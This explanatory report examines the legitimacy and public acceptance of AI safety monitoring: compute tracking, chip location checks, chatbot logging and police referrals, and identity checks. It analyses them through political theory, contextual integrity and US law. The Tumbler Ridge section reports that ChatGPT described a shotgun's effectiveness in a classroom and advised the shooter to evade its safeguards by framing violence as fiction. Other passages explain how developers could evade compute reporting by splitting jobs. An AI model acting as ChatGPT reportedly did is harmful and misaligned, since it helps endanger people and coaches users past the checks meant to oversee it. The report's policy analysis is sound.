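# Public consent to monitoring for AI safety: when compute tracking, chat logging and identity checks are accepted as legitimate

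## What is monitored, and what legitimacy and consent mean

Monitoring for AI safety means collecting information about who builds and uses powerful AI systems, and for what, to prevent serious harm. Companies do most of it, and governments do some. It takes three main forms. Compute monitoring tracks the processing power used to train and run AI models. Conversation logging stores users' messages and the model's answers so that software or staff can look for misuse. Identity checks require users or customers to prove their identity or age before they get access. All three affect people who never asked for them, which raises the questions of what could make such monitoring legitimate and whether public acceptance of it can last.

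### The three forms of monitoring

Compute monitoring would fall mostly to cloud companies, which rent out data centres full of specialised chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making these firms intermediaries between AI developers and the state, because they already hold much of the relevant information. From billing records and basic technical data, a provider can estimate how much compute a customer has used and whether the job was training a large model or running a finished one. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified 33 such models, from about a dozen developers, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. Even at the top of that range, a rule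 with this threshold would cover a few hundred developers at most, plus any firms that modify other companies' models. Some proposals would monitor more companies and people. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers add up each customer's compute and report the totals twice a year to the US export-control agency or to accredited auditors. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job they run, and its sample log includes a column for the user behind each job.

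Conversation logging affects far more people. ChatGPT alone has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, does the monitoring itself. Its *Usage policies* (2026) tell users that the company monitors and enforces its rules, and that people who break them may lose access. This is dragnet surveillance, which covers everyone, as opposed to targeted surveillance of particular suspects. The records can be intimate. When Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, 47% reported discussing health with it and 35% their personal finances. Very few conversations end up with the police. OpenAI reported over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement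 referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline to judge that figure by.

Identity checks come from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to verify their customers and watch for suspicious activity. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed a similar duty for firms that sell access to large amounts of compute. These checks apply to businesses, and the details a provider would verify include a customer's ultimate owners, key staff and stated purpose, according to Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Chatbot companies check individuals, often for age, which they can ask for or estimate. OpenAI is working to apply stricter limits on risky information to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent, according to Bot Mutiny's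 *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Such a rule also affects adults, because the company has to assess everyone's age to identify the minors.

The safety arguments differ between forms of monitoring. For compute, the problem is self-reporting. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none had an independent technical way to detect an omitted training run, which cloud records might reveal. Egan and Heim hoped for early warning of sudden jumps in capability, and the dangers they had in mind included automated cyberattacks and models that help non-experts design biological weapons. Their scheme also had a different kind of aim, which was to close a gap in US export controls that let Chinese organisations rent chips they were not allowed to buy.

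The stated aim of monitoring conversations is often to prevent violence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) opens with mass shootings, bombing attempts and threats against public officials. But the company looks for much more than violence. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) describes bans on accounts that OpenAI linked to romance scams and to a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. Someone who would gladly let software read their messages to stop a massacre has not thereby agreed to let it check them for fraud.

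### Legitimacy, acceptance and consent

The word "legitimacy" has two senses, and arguments about surveillance often switch between them. A power has normative legitimacy if it is rightfully held and used, and perceived legitimacy if the people subject to it believe that it is. The second sense goes back to the sociologist Max Weber. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that he counted a regime as legitimate if its people had a certain faith in it, whether out of tradition, devotion to a leader or trust in its legality. Philosophers mostly use the normative sense, but they disagree about what needs justifying. John Rawls thought it was the state's use of coercion, while Joseph Raz thought it was the state's claim to be obeyed. Rawls also considered legitimacy distinct from justice and less demanding, so on his view a legislature could legitimately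 pass an unjust monitoring law.

Acceptance means approving or tolerating a particular measure, as shown by surveys or behaviour. A person consents by giving permission, which makes acceptable something that would otherwise have wronged them. Some theorists think acceptance carries moral weight too. *Legitimacy as Affirmation* argues that citizens who affirm their state in effect license it to use its power against them, though it still distinguishes affirmation from consent.

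Suppose an interior ministry copies chat logs in bulk with no law that allows it, the logs lead to the arrest of a bomber, and most voters approve. The programme has acceptance and probably perceived legitimacy as well. On most accounts it still lacks normative legitimacy, because the ministry had no right to the logs and later public approval does not create that right.

Suppose a parliament openly debates and passes a law requiring proof of age for every chatbot. The courts uphold it, but most users hate it. Acceptance is low, yet the law has a good claim to normative legitimacy. Perceived legitimacy could be high or low, since many people resent a tax without doubting that parliament may levy it.

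Finally, suppose an employer permits only one chatbot, and an employee cannot do her job without it. She knows it stores everything she types. She appears in the company's statistics as a satisfied daily user, but her behaviour shows toleration at most, which falls well short of consent.

Real users may be more like that employee than the usage figures suggest. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and respondents on average doubted that theirs would stay private, yet many confided in the chatbot anyway. The survey does not show whether they lacked an alternative, misjudged the risk or thought the help was worth it, but it is a good reason not to infer approval from the number of users.

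### Individual consent and authorisation by law

Permission can come from a person or from a political community. A user who accepts a company's terms of service gives individual consent. It covers only that user, who can in principle withdraw it. A legislature gives collective authorisation by passing a law, which binds even people who opposed it or never heard of it.

John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who did most to make consent the basis of political authority, argued that nobody comes under political power without express or tacit consent, but that anyone who has joined a political community must then submit to its majority. Later philosophers disagreed about the role of consent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. A. John Simmons holds that only actual consent gives a particular state the right to be obeyed. Immanuel Kant asked instead whether everyone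 could have consented to a law. Jean-Jacques Rousseau and those who followed him based legitimacy on citizens' active part in making the laws.

Logging by AI companies rests largely on terms of service, so it has at most the individual consent of users to a private firm that nobody elected. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) sees a gap in legitimacy here that good procedure cannot close. Published rules, appeals and outside reviewers may make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but they do not justify its authority to make them. The EU's compute threshold, by contrast, is set in legislation. The American reporting rules of 2023 fell in between, because an elected president issued them by executive order without a vote in Congress.

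### Contextual integrity: one message, three recipients

A legitimate body can still send information where it should not go. The best-known theory of where information should go is contextual integrity, developed by Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech. In *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, Nissenbaum (2019) defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information, not as secrecy or control. By this definition, a churchgoer does not lose privacy by confessing to a priest, but does if the priest repeats the confession to a third party.

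A flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. A full description of a flow has five parameters: the data type, the subject (the person the data is about), the sender, the recipient and the conditions of transfer, such as consent, confidentiality, sale or legal compulsion. Nissenbaum calls these conditions the transmission principle.

Imagine that a man tells a chatbot that his brother-in-law owes him money and that tonight he is going to make him pay. The technology site Gizmodo has described how OpenAI handles a message that looks like a plan to harm someone: software flags the conversation, an employee reads it, and if that person sees an imminent threat, the company can report the user to the police. Along that route the five parameters take these values:

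| | User to company | Software to reviewer | Company to police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data type | A remark about a family quarrel | A possible threat | A report of a possible crime |
| Subject | The user and his brother-in-law | The same two people | A suspect and a possible victim |
| Sender | The user | The company's scanning software | The company |
| Recipient | The company's model and servers | An employee | Police officers |
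| Conditions of transfer | Terms of service | An automated flag | An employee's judgement that the threat is imminent |

The wording stays the same throughout, though almost everything around it changes. The brother-in-law is a subject from the beginning, even though he hasn't agreed to any terms of service.

The police could also demand the message, but the conditions for handing it over would be very different. In the US, for instance, the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for content between January and June 2026. In the following three months, the company made its 200-odd referrals on its own initiative. Requests and referrals are not directly comparable, and a request may not lead to disclosure, but voluntary reporting is clearly not a rare exception to a system of warrants.

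On this theory, a flow that breaks a settled norm is suspect but may still be justified. Nissenbaum presumes that the existing norm should stand, then compares old and new on three levels: the interests of those affected, ethical and political values such as freedom of speech, and the purposes of the setting. The interests here include the safety of both the brother-in-law and a user who was only letting off steam. Debates about "balancing" privacy against security usually weigh such interests without considering the setting's purposes. Nissenbaum's example is medicine, where patients who fear that their records will be shared may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. Something similar could happen with chatbots. If angry people learn that the police may read what they type, some will stop typing it, leaving nothing to report and no chance to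 talk them down.

Nissenbaum's theory is less reliable for chatbots than for doctors because it depends on settled norms, and a person may use the same chatbot as a search engine at one moment and a confidant at another. She concedes that many new practices have no obvious precedent, but thinks an analyst can still map the flow of information and judge it on the three levels.

The public may also weigh fewer factors than the theory includes. Earlier studies by Nissenbaum and Kirsten Martin found people sensitive to all five parameters. Tran and colleagues ran a vignette experiment, in which people rate short scenarios whose details vary at random. Each of the 300 participants rated 30 scenarios about the sharing of their ChatGPT history. Their ratings did not detectably depend on whether the recipient was a hospital, a government agency or a technology company, or on whether the purpose was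 advertising or fighting terrorism. Informed consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details did affect the ratings. Perhaps the participants disliked all sharing and cared mainly about protections.

### When acceptance is durable

Public acceptance of a monitoring scheme is easiest to measure when the scheme is new, but it may also be least meaningful then. Acceptance is durable if it survives a leak, a case of misuse, a change of government and the fading of the original threat.

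Chat logs have already leaked. Tran and colleagues recount that the chatbot provider WotNot exposed more than 340,000 logs in December 2024, and that in August 2025 Google turned out to be indexing ChatGPT conversations, some containing passport numbers and medical records. Chatbot use still kept growing. ChatGPT had passed 900 million weekly users by February 2026, as DoNews notes, and 1.2 billion by December. But an analysis of 2.5 million Reddit posts, which Tran and colleagues cite, found that ChatGPT users grew more sensitive about privacy after security incidents. Acceptance therefore held up if judged by behaviour but weakened if judged by attitudes.

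Misuse can come from outsiders or from the people in charge of the data. Nissenbaum thinks that when the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data, people were outraged both by the lack of consent and because they found the firm an unacceptable recipient. She also imagines the US Census Bureau giving raw data to the immigration authorities. This would be function creep, the gradual use of a monitoring system for aims other than its original one. The usual safeguard is purpose limitation, a rule that data collected for one aim may not be used for another. The five parameters do not capture such misuse well because they describe how data reaches a recipient, not what the recipient then does with it. Nissenbaum has become more receptive to a colleague's suggestion to add "use" as a sixth parameter.

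A change of government can end monitoring or put it in new hands. The American reporting rules lasted from October 2023 until a new administration revoked them in January 2025, before the public could get used to them or turn against them. Monitoring that passes to a new government is more uncomfortable for the people recorded, because their stored conversations outlast the government that was in office when they typed them. People who trusted that government may not trust the next one.

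People who accept monitoring because they fear an attack will have no reason to accept it once the fear passes, unless they have another reason, such as a belief that whoever is watching has the right to. Weber thought that faith in an order produces more stable behaviour than self-interest or habit does, and Abiri argues that durable policy depends on public recognition as well as good performance. If they are right, approval ratings taken while the danger is fresh will be a poor guide to which schemes last, and people's belief in the authority behind the schemes will be a better one.

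## Monitoring of computing power

As first proposed, compute monitoring would affect very few people and reveal little about them beyond who they are and how much computing power they bought. Whether it stays that limited depends mainly on where the law sets the reporting threshold and how much of a computing job the monitor may inspect.

### From the customer check to the report

Under the scheme that Egan and Heim proposed in 2023, providers would estimate each customer's compute from the bill. Providers charge by the chip-hour (one chip rented for one hour) and know how fast their chips run, so they can convert hours into operations. Large customers often state in the contract how much they will buy. For everyone else, the provider would keep a running count and begin the identity check before the customer reached the threshold.

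The provider would first check the company's registration, tax number and directors. It would also record the birth dates, nationalities, home addresses and government ID numbers of key staff and of anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. It would compare these names with official sanctions and export-control lists and ask for an outline of the project. It would then watch for unexpected usage, such as activity that looks like training from a customer who planned to run a finished model.

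The provider would report only customers who fit a government's high-risk profile. Egan and Heim suggested warning signs including unclear funding, an order for far more compute than today's leading models need, and directors affiliated with research institutions in a country of concern. Affiliation is a much cruder sign than the size of an order, and it would put some scientists under suspicion because of their employer, whatever they used the compute for.

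AI developers could evade compute monitoring in the same way that bank customers have evaded reporting rules. US banks must report transactions above $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim recount that few complied until regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985. Customers responded by splitting their transactions into smaller ones, which is known as structuring. An AI developer could do the same by dividing a job among five cloud companies, each of which would see only a fifth of it. To catch this, the companies would have to pool their customer records, which US antitrust law may restrict, or a government agency would have to collect them all. Either approach would create a more sensitive database than any one provider holds now.

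In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed that compute providers keep records and also check customers' claims about their computing jobs. Providers would cut off customers who broke the rules, much as airlines verify passengers' identities and can refuse to let them board.

In the hardware study of April 2026, Ansari rated the use of billing and technical records as deployable now, and customer checks as "near-term" because they are simple for one provider but need coordination between many. Billing and technical records miss companies that run their own data centres, as several leading AI developers do. Electricity meters can reveal a large cluster wherever it is, but their readings cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would raise a false alarm.

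### The arithmetic of a threshold

The American reporting rules of 2023 applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Take a chip that can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose this one achieves 40% of its top speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴. The job then takes:

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A customer with 10,000 such chips would need about 289 days. The table covers lower thresholds, assuming an illustrative rent of $2 per chip-hour.

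| Threshold (operations) | Chip-hours | Chips needed to finish in 30 days | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 69 million | 96,000 | $139 million |
| 10²⁵ | 6.9 million | 9,600 | $14 million |
| 10²⁴ | 690,000 | 960 | $1.4 million |
| 10²³ | 69,000 | 96 | $139,000 |

Spending $139 million on chips is a deliberate decision. The $14 million cost at 10²⁵ operations also helps explain why the EU's threshold covers so few developers. Egan and Heim wanted the requirements to start at roughly the compute used for GPT-4, whose training cost an estimated $50 million, so that they would apply only to companies able to afford the paperwork. But a well-funded university group could cross a threshold of 10²³, and its cloud provider would then be collecting the home addresses of people who have nothing to do with the most powerful AI systems.

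The weak point in the calculation is the 40% utilisation figure. An invoice shows how long a customer had the chips, but not how much of their capacity was used. The same 69 million chip-hours would amount to 5 × 10²⁵ operations at 20% utilisation and 2.5 × 10²⁶ at 100%. To get a better figure, a provider has to look at technical data on how the chips are running, which is slightly more intrusive than reading its own bills.

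Egan and Heim expected that governments might also lower the threshold as more efficient methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Even a fixed threshold covers more companies over time, because training compute for leading systems has doubled about every six months, according to Ansari. Egan and Heim proposed regular reviews, in which governments could also raise the threshold if society became better at coping with the risks.

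A bigger change would be to count inference, the running of a finished model. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU's threshold, the revoked American one and the UK's voluntary approach, and found that none covers inference. This leaves a gap, because a model can make up for less training by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times. For example, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ with enough inference. In the table, these amounts correspond to 96,000 and 960 chips.

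Some evidence suggests that developers can make this trade. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. They conclude that rules aimed at trained models need additions, including oversight of the cloud services that run them.

Those additions could affect many more businesses. A company that keeps 800 of the chips in the example busy all year performs about 10²⁵ operations, and it could do so by answering customers' questions. Reporting its yearly total would still reveal nothing about those customers, so it also would not show whether any of them was using the model to plan a cyberattack. To find out, a regulator would have to look at individual requests, which would turn compute monitoring into conversation logging. Ansari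 points out that monitoring each query affects users' privacy far more directly than monitoring each training run.

### Totals, workload type and content

Usage totals are the least intrusive information a provider could report. They contain almost nothing personal, but they may still be commercially sensitive, because competitors can infer from a sudden rise that a new model is coming.

Software can often recognise AI training from power use, network traffic, and chip and memory activity, without reading any of the customer's data. Ansari reports that classifiers have achieved 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. That figure comes from settings where customers cooperated, and nobody has systematically tested classifiers on disguised jobs. Accuracy also drops when a customer spreads training across several providers.

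Even 95% accuracy would be poor if a provider scanned every job. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and the classifier is wrong about 5% of each group. It will correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others, so more than four in five flags will be false. A high compute threshold largely solves this, because very few jobs are big enough to need classifying and the provider can ask those customers what they are doing. The technique therefore suits targeted checks on huge jobs much better than scans of every job.

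Content includes the training data, the code and the model itself. Heim and colleagues found that providers would need direct access to a customer's code and data to check details such as what data a model was trained on or whether its developer had run a particular safety test. Such access may also affect people outside the AI industry. A hospital's training data, for example, may contain the records of patients who have no contract with the cloud provider and may never have heard of it.

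Confidential computing may avoid the problem. It runs a job inside a sealed part of the hardware that even the cloud provider cannot read. In principle, the hardware could sign a statement about the job, for instance that it stayed below a compute threshold, without disclosing anything else. But Ansari reported in April 2026 that the versions then available for AI chips did not work across several chips, while the largest training runs use thousands.

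Until such methods work at scale, totals of computing power are the easiest information to justify collecting but the least useful for spotting danger. They can identify the companies likely to build the most capable models, but they cannot show what a model is for, and Egan and Heim acknowledged that some small models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons. After an attack that used a small model, there would be strong pressure to lower the threshold or inspect content, and the public's earlier acceptance of totals would be little evidence of its view of either change.

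### What the US Constitution allows

In *Compute Monitoring*, a note in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, Lu (2025) argues that American law draws a similar line between totals and content. In Lu's view, the government can probably require cloud providers to report usage totals but probably cannot require them to break their customers' encryption.

The Fourth Amendment and its warrant requirement apply only where people can reasonably expect privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation for information they voluntarily give to a company. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied this doctrine to the phone numbers a person dials, as distinct from what the person says on the call. Lu compares compute purchases and usage logs to the dialled numbers, and encrypted files to the conversation. The Court has since become more protective of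 digital records, for example by requiring a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. Lu adds that customers who encrypt their data have made a deliberate effort to keep it private.

The legality of a search also depends on who decides to make it. The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a cloud company may inspect files for its own business reasons, but a company that searches because the law compels it may count as the government's agent. In *United States v. Miller*, a federal appeals court held that Google was not an agent when it scanned for images of child sexual abuse, because the law required it to report what it found but not to search. By that logic, a law requiring providers to report training runs they already know about would be fairly safe from a Fourth Amendment challenge, but one requiring them to examine customers' data would not.

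Even in court, a cloud contract is doubtful evidence of consent to a government search. Some courts have held that accepting terms of service gives up Fourth Amendment protection, but others disagree. In *United States v. Warshak*, an appeals court found that people could expect privacy in their email even though the provider had reserved a right of access.

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to make people and businesses speak. Courts allow mandatory disclosures that are purely factual, uncontroversial and not too burdensome. Lu thinks that names, dates and amounts of compute pass this test, but that a provider's opinion on whether a model could help hackers might not. The label "training run" passes easily if the customer has stated it, but is less certain to pass if it comes from a classifier that is sometimes wrong.

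Lu finds forced decryption harder to defend, because a provider would have to write software that defeats its own security. Several courts have treated encryption code as speech, so Lu thinks an order to write such software would likely be compelled speech. The government would then need a compelling reason and a narrow measure, and a back door into every customer's data is not a narrow way to find a few dangerous projects. Americans have argued about built-in government access since the Clipper chip of the 1990s, but the courts have never decided whether such an order is compelled speech. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to help unlock a gunman's iPhone, but it then got in by other means, and the dispute ended without a final ruling.

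The best reply is that such code is functional rather than expressive. Lu cites the legal scholars Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, who argue that purely functional code falls outside the First Amendment, but answers that encryption expresses the providers' public commitment to privacy, so the code is both. This answer is too broad. By the same reasoning, a carmaker that advertises speed could call a mandatory speed limiter compelled speech. A cloud company forced to build a back door would also remain free to denounce it.

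The Fourth Amendment is probably a firmer basis for protecting content, but the law professor Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create a reasonable expectation of privacy. This is because it resembles writing in code or in a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has never protected from being deciphered. Lu replies that a modern encryption key, unlike a foreign language, cannot be learned or guessed. The Supreme Court's decisions on phones, which came after Kerr's article, favour Lu's side. Even if Lu is right, the Fourth Amendment would protect customers only against searches without a warrant.

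### Location checks and meters on the chip

Cloud records are no help once someone smuggles a chip to a company that does not cooperate. Some proposals therefore put the monitoring on the chip itself.

The most practical version checks location. A server at a known place sends the chip a cryptographic challenge that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but not closer. Using several servers can narrow down the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years, and rates the software version as near-term.

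A location check reveals where a company keeps its equipment, but not how the company uses it. A meter on the chip would count operations, even in a private data centre. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters, but these were designed for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them. According to the estimates Ansari collected, a secure meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

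Some designs would also let an authority slow or disable a chip if its licence had expired or its location could not be confirmed. Ansari considers the main obstacle political, because whoever held this power to disable chips would have power over every country that depended on them. A government might well accept chips that report their location but refuse chips that the United States could disable.

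The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require exporters to track advanced chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, publicly objected in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster's account is secondhand and comes from a supporter of the bill, though it fits Ansari's rating.

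On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the US (newer companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the software can track processors for US government audits. These customers will have to accept monitoring to do business with Nvidia, before any legislature has voted to require it.

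That vote may come soon. On December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The act was not yet law. Under the version Faisal describes, the Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad, so exporters might not have to use signals from the chip.

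### Which rules apply now

The US came closest to Egan and Heim's scheme in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed a rule for cloud companies. According to Allison and Triolo's *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (2024), the rule would have required American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers and report any who trained large AI models. The reports would have covered the expected compute, the start and end dates, the model and the customer's cybersecurity record, including past breaches. Cloud companies did not already have all of this information and would have had to ask customers for the rest. The government could also have ordered them to close the accounts of customers it considered dangerous.

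The proposal applied only to foreigners, who had no say in electing the government that would receive their data. A group of French experts warned President Macron that it threatened privacy and trade secrets and could "reinforce American dominance". Its legal basis was also weak. It rested on emergency powers and two executive orders, one of which, the order behind the 2023 reporting rules, has since been revoked. That still left the emergency powers and President Trump's January 2021 order on identifying foreign cloud customers. The department had aimed to finish the rule by the end of 2024, but Lu still described it as a draft in autumn 2025.

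The EU's threshold is in force, but the duties attached to it apply to model developers. Goemans and colleagues describe the laws that California and New York drew up in 2025 as focused on developers too. An earlier California bill that also used a compute threshold was vetoed in 2024.

A different American rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, does require some data centres to investigate their customers. Its purpose is to stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around export controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres and chip exporters must check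 who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, according to the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The threshold is low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives it as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines the speed of the chips with the precision of their calculations. About 750 chips of the kind in the earlier example would reach it, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, and they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule counts available capacity rather than completed work, so a customer can reach the threshold without training any model.

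The rule makes an exception for the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts. A data centre relying on that exception has to know what its customer is running, so a rule about quantities also requires information about the type of workload. The government issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The system is already operating, and companies and citizens have until January 19, 2027 to object.

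## Logging of conversations and reports to the police

The large chatbot companies look through what users type for plans to commit a shooting, which records of computing power would not reveal. They decide largely for themselves when to call the police.

### From message to police report

In the earlier example, a man tells a chatbot that tonight he will make his brother-in-law pay what he owes. After software flags the conversation, a person reviews it. At OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*, a small team trained on the company's usage policies reviews the conversations of users who appear to be planning to harm others. A reviewer may notice something the software missed, such as that the man has just spent half an hour drafting a filing for small-claims court.

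The reviewer can close the case, warn the user, ban him or refer him to the police. A warning keeps him on the service, where the chatbot can still try to calm him and the company can still see what he writes. A ban ends both, and he can move to another chatbot the same evening. The ban stops him from misusing that company's model but does little to protect the brother-in-law.

OpenAI refers a case to the police if its reviewers find "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A threat is credible if the user might carry it out, and imminent if they might do so soon. OpenAI could therefore decide not to report a detailed plan for an attack that is months away.

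Anthropic's wording is broader. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘You are never truly anonymous’* that the company's privacy policy, in force since September 10, 2026, allows it to share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm need not be imminent. When a government asks for data, Anthropic normally insists on valid legal process, except in emergencies that may result in imminent physical harm or death, according to Dellinger (2026) in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*. Both clauses allow Anthropic to share data but don't require it to, so users can't tell from them which threats it will report.

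How long a message stays available for review depends on the company and the type of customer. Under terms introduced in autumn 2025, Anthropic removed deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but it could keep chats that broke its rules for two years and the safety scores its software gave them for seven years. If users let it train models on their chats, it could keep those chats for five years. Anthropic has since updated its privacy policy, so these periods may have changed. OpenAI also promised in 2025 to erase deleted chats within 30 days, with exceptions for legal and security reasons. That year, a US court hearing a copyright suit by the *New York Times* ordered OpenAI to preserve even deleted chats. The order applied to new chats from May until September, and the users were not parties to the case.

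The court's order did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise version. OpenAI also let firms that built its models into their own products apply for "zero data retention", under which it stored none of their users' messages. By default, it kept them for up to 30 days to look for abuse. As a result, someone using a chatbot through an employer could have more privacy than the same person at home, because the employer had the bargaining power to ask for it. Zero data retention also means that reviewers cannot go back to those conversations.

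### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia. An automated review had flagged messages that referred to gun violence. Employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police but decided that the account did not meet the "imminent and credible risk" standard. The company told BetaKit that it had banned the user for misusing its models "in furtherance of violent activities".

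On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. Five of the dead were pupils at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, according to The Canadian Press's *‘Horrifying’* (2026). OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack. The public learned of the earlier flag from the *Wall Street Journal*.

Eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, so OpenAI's staff may well have applied their standard correctly. If so, the fault lay in the standard, which gave them no way to report someone they considered too dangerous to keep as a customer but not dangerous enough for an emergency call. After the ban, the company could no longer monitor that account for signs that the danger was growing.

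Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa and said afterwards that "internal review alone is not sufficient when public safety is at stake". The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company changed its approach. OpenAI later told the government that it was strengthening its criteria for referrals, according to arcanistzed's *The Safe Social Media Act Has a Chatbot Problem*. The company made about 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, after that promise, but without a baseline it is impossible to tell how much difference the new criteria made.

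In September the American magazine *Mother Jones* published an account of the conversations without disclosing its sources. According to the summary in The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), ChatGPT vividly described the effectiveness of a shotgun in a classroom and advised the shooter to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. If the account is accurate, the failure began with the model's answers, which a company can correct without reporting anyone. The reviewers' job also looks harder, because fiction is probably the most common innocent explanation for violent messages and would have been a disguise in this case.

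The same week, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether a call could have done so depends on how officers would have responded to a report of disturbing messages in mid-2025, and whether they would still have been paying attention eight months later. In October a 30-year-old from Washington state was arrested and charged with conspiracy over the shooting (Holliday, 2026, *‘I shot them’*). If prosecutors prove the charge, someone besides OpenAI's staff also had some warning.

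Canadian authorities have struggled to find out what OpenAI's staff saw. The company refused to give British Columbia the shooter's chat history, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). When the province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case, the company asked the B.C. Supreme Court to review the order, The Canadian Press reports in *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). OpenAI has also lost a bid to keep the logs secret, according to the headline of Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. For months, ministers and voters argued over whether OpenAI should have reported messages that only it could read.

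### An arrest in Florida

Anthropic did report a user to law enforcement in a case that became public on September 30. A 30-year-old woman in Florida had allegedly told its chatbot, Claude, that she was about to shoot up the local sheriff's office, in a message the arrest report dates to September 26. The next day she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance and that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, its reviewers passed them to law enforcement, and deputies arrested her at home without incident.

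She said she used AI like a "diary", according to the sheriff, Carmine Marceno. Marceno warned users in a statement that "you are never truly anonymous". She faces a charge of making written threats of violence, which carries up to 15 years in prison, according to Dellinger. The court set her arraignment for November 2.

The messages named a target, a weapon and a time, so they would probably have met OpenAI's stricter standard too. Deputies could not safely have assumed that she was only venting, but nobody can know whether she would have acted, so the case does not prove that reporting prevented a shooting.

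The diary remark also matters legally, because the Florida statute applies to threats sent in a way that allows another person to view them. A threat written in a paper notebook and shown to nobody does not qualify. Whether a threat typed to Claude qualifies may depend on whether Anthropic's reviewers count as viewers. If they do, the monitoring that uncovered the threat also helped make it a crime.

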